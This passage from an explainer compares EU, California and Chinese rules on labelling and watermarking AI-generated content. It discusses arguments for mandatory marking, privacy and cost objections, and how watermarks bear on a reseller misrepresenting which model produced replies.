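| In effect since | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 2 August 2026, after a delay from January | 1 September 2025 |
| Media covered | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
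| Hidden mark | Machine-readable mark; the Code asks for metadata and a watermark | Hidden disclosure with the company, system, version, time and a unique identifier | Metadata with the company's name or code and a content number; watermark encouraged |
| Identifying the user | Not required | Not required, and the public detector must not reveal personal data | Records of users who receive copies without a visible label |

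California's AI Transparency Act applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users, and it leaves out text, the medium that is hardest to mark. It is stricter than the EU's rules about altered copies of a licensed system, because a company that learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours. From January 2027, large online platforms in California may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely used standard, whereas the EU's Code only encourages platforms to preserve it.

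China relies more on labels that people can see or hear. A user can ask for a copy without one, but the company must then keep information about the recipient for at least six months. Investigators can use these records to trace some unlabelled content to a person. The records could also expose an anonymous critic, and the EU's rules don't require them.

### The case for compulsion and the objections

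Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, argued in MIT Technology Review (2023) that watermarks on AI-generated content should be mandatory. One reason is that a company that marks its text may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a law removes that disadvantage among companies that obey it. OpenAI's record fits this account, because it held back its text detector in 2024 but began marking ChatGPT's text in the EU shortly before the second deadline. The law seems the most likely cause, though the timing doesn't prove it.

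A law has much less effect on people who avoid compliant services. In Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*, Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute pointed out that technology companies' voluntary pledge on election deepfakes didn't cover jailbroken or open-source models without C2PA. Article 50(2) reaches further because it binds companies that build products on open models, but it can't make a fraudster who runs an open model at home add a mark.

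If serious offenders learn to avoid marked services, innocent people will make up a larger share of those a detector flags, which makes false accusations more troubling. Restricting text detectors to experts may prevent some careless accusations, but it makes it harder for an accused student to run the test independently.

Cost matters most to small companies, which may need to buy marking tools, maintain a detector and document their tests. Under the Code, they can use the watermark and test results of a model developer or another supplier. They remain legally responsible if these are inadequate, so a small company should probably ask for the supplier's error rates first.

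Metadata can also reveal more than people intend. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, commented on an earlier draft of the Code. It asked that companies record personal data only when strictly necessary or when the user chose it, and be allowed to remove it from provenance records on request. The final Code instructs signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the AI label and recommends storing any that is needed separately. Its clause on preserving metadata doesn't mention removal at a person's request, although EU data protection law still applies.

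### A marked reply from the wrong model

None of these rules gives a customer proof of which model answered. The EU's Code lets a company put the model's name and version in the signed metadata, and California requires the system's name and version, but a signature shows only that the company made the claim. A reseller that passes off Qwen2.5-7B as GPT-4o-mini could mark every reply correctly and still deceive its customers.

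A missing watermark might expose the reseller. If a developer marks all of a model's text and a large batch of long replies contains no trace of the mark, another model probably wrote them or someone removed the mark. To check, the customer would need access to the developer's detector and would need to know that marking was turned on. OpenAI lets its API customers choose whether to turn it on, so an honest reseller's replies could also be unmarked.
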